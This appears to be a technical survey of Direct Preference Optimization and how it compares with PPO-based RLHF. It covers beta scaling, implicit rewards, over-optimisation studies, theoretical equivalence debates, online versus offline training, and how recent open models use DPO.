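DPO still needs the reference policy, since the loss measures every change relative to it. It also keeps β, but on a fixed scale. In PPO, the effect of β depends on how the code normalises the reward, whereas in DPO the gap between two responses' implicit rewards is always the log odds of preferring one to the other. A 73% preference corresponds to a gap of 1, so the responses' log ratios should differ by 10 nats at β = 0.1 and by 2 nats at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 64 pairs.

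A PPO run can adjust β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. With DPO, as Lambert notes, the dataset and β determine in advance the solution that training moves towards. Getting a different KL divergence requires stopping early or retraining with another β, and measuring the divergence requires sampling from the policy.

The DPO paper reports good results with almost no tuning. According to Lambert, however, other groups took until about autumn 2023 to find the data and settings that made DPO work well in open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

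DPO also keeps a form of reward model, the implicit reward, which can score any response from its probabilities under the trained and reference policies. It may be less accurate than a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons, in the same order and with the same learning rate. The implicit reward predicted held-out human choices less accurately at all three model sizes, with four random seeds each. They suggest that it is harder to learn because a reward model can change its score through one final layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to produce the same difference in reward.

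## Which problems remained after the reward model was removed

DPO avoids most of PPO's computational overhead and instability, but over-optimisation still occurs without the reward model. In several comparisons, DPO has also performed worse than methods that score newly generated samples with a separate reward model.

### Quality still rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in DPO, SLiC and identity preference optimisation (IPO). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each method and size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

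For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, much as the gold scores had in Gao and colleagues' experiments with PPO and best-of-n. At a given β, the smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy and got worse almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. With small values of β, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies were usually at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so a full pass can be too much training.

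The researchers fitted the win rates with Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The fits confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they do not show which formula is right. The study also included no PPO runs, so it cannot show whether DPO over-optimises more or less than PPO.

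With DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons predicted the win rate well. With IPO there was a weak relation, but only because larger models had both better training metrics and higher win rates. Anyone running DPO therefore needs to save early checkpoints, sample from them and have people or a strong model judge the results.

Part of the problem is length, which DPO learns to exploit when labellers favour longer responses. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed the win rate at each KL divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell as the divergence increased. Length also explained more of the variation in the implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length.

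### How this happens without a reward model

DPO's implicit reward can be wrong about text that the preference comparisons do not cover. In PPO, a reward model's errors affect the policy through sampled responses, each of which is subject to a KL penalty. In DPO, the implicit reward and the policy are the same network, so an error in one is immediately an error in the other.

The comparisons leave many such errors possible, as the earlier example with an uncompared response C showed. A dataset of 65,000 pairs imposes at most 65,000 constraints on the policy, far fewer than the number of possible responses.

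Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem to test whether training moves probability to responses outside the preference dataset. In it, a small recurrent network chooses one of three actions at each step, and the dataset holds one preferred sequence and one rejected sequence. They first trained the network on the preferred sequence with supervised fine-tuning, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the dataset, and the probability of the sequences in the dataset fell.

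A fall in the preferred responses' probability does not by itself mean that training has failed. If the reference policy was fine-tuned on the preferred responses, those responses resemble samples from it, and their average log ratio is roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This average is zero at the start and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. In the Reddit experiments, quality first improved while the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only later. It is more useful to know where the lost probability went, which can only be found by sampling from the policy. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls the underlying problem likelihood underdetermination and blames it for behaviour that looks like reward hacking in models trained without a reward model.

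### The same optimum on paper

Researchers disagree about how much of the equivalence between DPO and KL-regularised reinforcement learning survives in practice.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) argue in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that ordinary training breaks the equivalence between DPO and KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The derivation of DPO inverts the formula for the best of all possible policies, but real training searches a smaller set because the network has limited capacity, training stops early, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. When every pair has only one label, DPO relies on such limits to keep the policy near the reference policy, so the result depends on when training stopped as well as on β.

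They proved that under a constraint of this kind, DPO's best policy can differ from the best policy for the true reward under the KL-regularised objective. In a test with three possible responses, they trained one policy on each objective and added the same weight-decay penalty to both. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and moved apart as it grew. The researchers also rederived the DPO loss from a Gaussian estimation problem unrelated to reinforcement learning, to show that the loss should be judged by its behaviour, not its derivation. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) published a later version of this argument in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*.

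In DPO's defence, *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) proves that standard DPO and standard RLHF have the same optimal solutions even when the search covers a restricted set of policies. This is compatible with the result of Hu, He and Wipf because they compare DPO with reinforcement learning on the true reward, while the proof uses a reward learned from the comparisons DPO trains on.

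In the earlier example of a network that must keep A twice as likely as B, DPO missed the best policy for the true reward. If the reward model has the same restriction as the policy and trains on the same pairs, it learns exactly DPO's implicit reward, and the best policy for that reward is DPO's policy.

The argument from learning constraints is therefore a good reason not to credit DPO's results to its derivation. But it only weakly supports preferring PPO, because Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that PPO also stops early and misses its target.

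### When each method should win

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out what happens when one of the networks is too limited. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each policy by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
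| **Policy can represent the target** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Reinforcement learning is at least as good | Either can win; they tie if the two networks can express the same rewards |

DPO has the advantage when the reward model is the weaker component, because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons. InstructGPT may have been such a case, since its reward model was much smaller than its largest policy. When the policy is the weaker component, a good reward model can still identify the best policy that the language model can represent. DPO may miss that policy, and training on fresh samples does not always help.

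DPO can also need many more comparisons than a reward model to reach the same error. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model trained to look for a few relevant features has an error of about k ln d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the first expression is about 14 times the second, ignoring constants and smaller terms. This proves that such a gap can exist but doesn't measure it for language models, whose rewards may not be sparse in this way.

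### Faults that come from the shared objective

Some recent criticisms of DPO apply equally to reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best policy under the KL-regularised objective gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. DPO can then lower its loss while the policy still favours the rejected response.

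DPO can leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one, but so can KL-regularised reinforcement learning. In the earlier example of a long preferred response, the KL-regularised target itself gives a higher probability to the rejected response, and DPO's loss is lowest at that same target. The derivation does not require the preferred response to end up more probable than the rejected one.

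Yang and colleagues have a stronger case when they warn that DPO's updates weaken during training. For that pair at β = 0.1, the weight on the update is 0.5 at the start and would be 0.09 when the two responses became equally likely. Their remedy adds a constraint that favours the preferred response outright, which changes the objective. For pairs like this one, the constraint requires a very large shift even when the preference is slight.

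Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove that no loss in a family that includes DPO and IPO can both improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor and leave it unchanged where it is already ideal, meaning that its probabilities match human preferences. Suppose 73% of people prefer the first of two responses, and the reference policy already gives it a probability of 0.73. DPO raises that to 0.88 at β = 1 and to 0.99998 at β = 0.1. KL-regularised reinforcement learning has the same target, so bringing back the reward model would not help. A different objective might, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* proposes several that avoid the problem.

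### PPO against DPO, and online against offline training

The original DPO paper left open whether DPO or PPO works better. In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared the two directly in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and found that PPO performed better. In a broader comparison the same year, Tang, Guo and colleagues found that online training, which samples fresh responses from the policy, performed better than offline training, which uses a fixed dataset.

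The two teams explained the gap differently, according to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). Xu and colleagues pointed to the preference data's poor coverage of possible responses and to a harder optimisation problem for offline methods. Tang, Guo and colleagues tested and rejected several explanations, and concluded that feedback on the policy's own responses is more useful than feedback on other text.

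PPO and DPO differ in both the optimiser and the data, so Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for both offline and online training. Both runs started from the same supervised Pythia model and used the same Reddit comparisons, settings and number of updates. The offline run trained on the comparisons directly. For the online run, they first trained a reward model on the comparisons, then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as the new pair.

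With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training, with no new human labels, also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. The researchers had tuned offline DPO heavily, and it scored well above earlier published results, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the gap.

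### Why a separate reward model might help

This result is puzzling because the reward model is trained only on the comparisons that DPO also uses, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches should reach the same optimum if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards.

They think this is because judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. They compare it to a maze, where checking a route only means confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model scores a complete response, while a DPO policy has to encode the same preferences in its next-token probabilities, which depend on everything that could follow each token. If the true reward is simple, a reward model can learn it from fewer examples, and reinforcement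 learning then has to consider only the policies that are best for simple rewards.

Several results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as those the same size as the policy. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple and that a small reward model is not much of a disadvantage here, which weakens one argument for DPO. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out choices better than rewards computed from a policy's token probabilities. DPO's implicit reward, which also uses the reference policy, predicted them worst.

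The researchers then chose tasks in which writing a summary should be no harder than judging one. When summaries were two words long, online training raised the win rate of an offline DPO policy by about 1 percentage point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, online training added nothing. Judging a summary by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can write it out.

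The evidence against the rival explanations is less complete. Nearly tripling the number of online training examples barely helped, so the benefit of online training does not come simply from having more examples. The researchers also replaced the original comparisons with pairs written by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online training from that model then did no better than offline DPO. This would be expected if the source of the responses mattered, because the offline data now came from the starting policy too. Online training still improved the finished DPO policy, but that round also used fresh samples from a new policy. The experiments are good evidence that reward models are easier to learn, at least for summaries, but they do not show that fresh samples have no value of their own.

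### Fitting the optimum to fresh and stored samples

The formula behind DPO is also useful when a reward is available, because at the optimum the modified reward, r − β ln(π/π_ref), is the same for every response to a prompt.

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, turn this into a training method called AGRO. It samples several responses to a prompt and minimises the variance of their modified rewards. The variance is zero only at the target distribution, and this is true whichever policy wrote the responses, as long as that policy could have written anything the reference policy could. The gradient for n responses is

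∇loss = −(β/n) Σ ( R_i − average R of the other responses ) ∇ ln π(y_i | x)

where R_i is the modified reward of response i. On fresh samples, this is essentially RLOO with the KL penalty in the reward. With two stored responses it resembles IPO, except that the measured difference in reward replaces IPO's fixed target.

Tang and colleagues show in a small simulation that the obvious alternative for stored samples does not reach the target. This alternative applies the ordinary policy gradient to the rewards and adds the gradient of the KL penalty. In the three-response example, with samples from the reference policy, β = 1 and a separate weight for each response, it drives the probability of A towards zero, although A's target probability is 0.28. The penalty's gradient shrinks as A becomes rarer, but A still appears in the stored data at its old rate, and each appearance pushes its probability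 down.

AGRO also outperformed the baseline algorithms on mathematical reasoning problems. It suits teams that have a checker or a reward model and want to reuse old samples. It does not replace DPO for teams that have only comparisons, because it requires a score for every response.

### What developers use

DPO is still commonly used to train open models, usually as one of several stages. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, describes how four recent models used it.

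| Model | Date | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | A length-normalised version on partly fresh samples, before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Combined with a loss for single responses labelled good or bad, on data scored by a reward model |

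Two of these recipes combine DPO with the methods it was meant to replace. Nemotron 3 uses a reward model to prepare the data, and LFM2 ends with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, uses GRPO for its reinforcement learning.

Most DPO training now also uses preference labels from a strong model instead of human ones. For Olmo 3, the team drew on a finding that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. The preferred response can come from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. No one has to compare the two, because the larger model's response is automatically labelled as preferred. This is closer to learning from a stronger model than to learning from the human comparisons that the Bradley–Terry model describes. The reference policy wrote neither response, so the data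 also lack the coverage that DPO's theory requires. For Tülu 3, an earlier model, the developers found that including some of the model's own responses helped.

Lambert suggests that DPO appears less often in the most capable models because their developers have the engineers to run methods that can achieve better results. On this view, DPO reliably produces a good model but not the best one. This is an informed guess, though it is consistent with the comparisons of online and offline methods. Lambert also considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the base model and the data.
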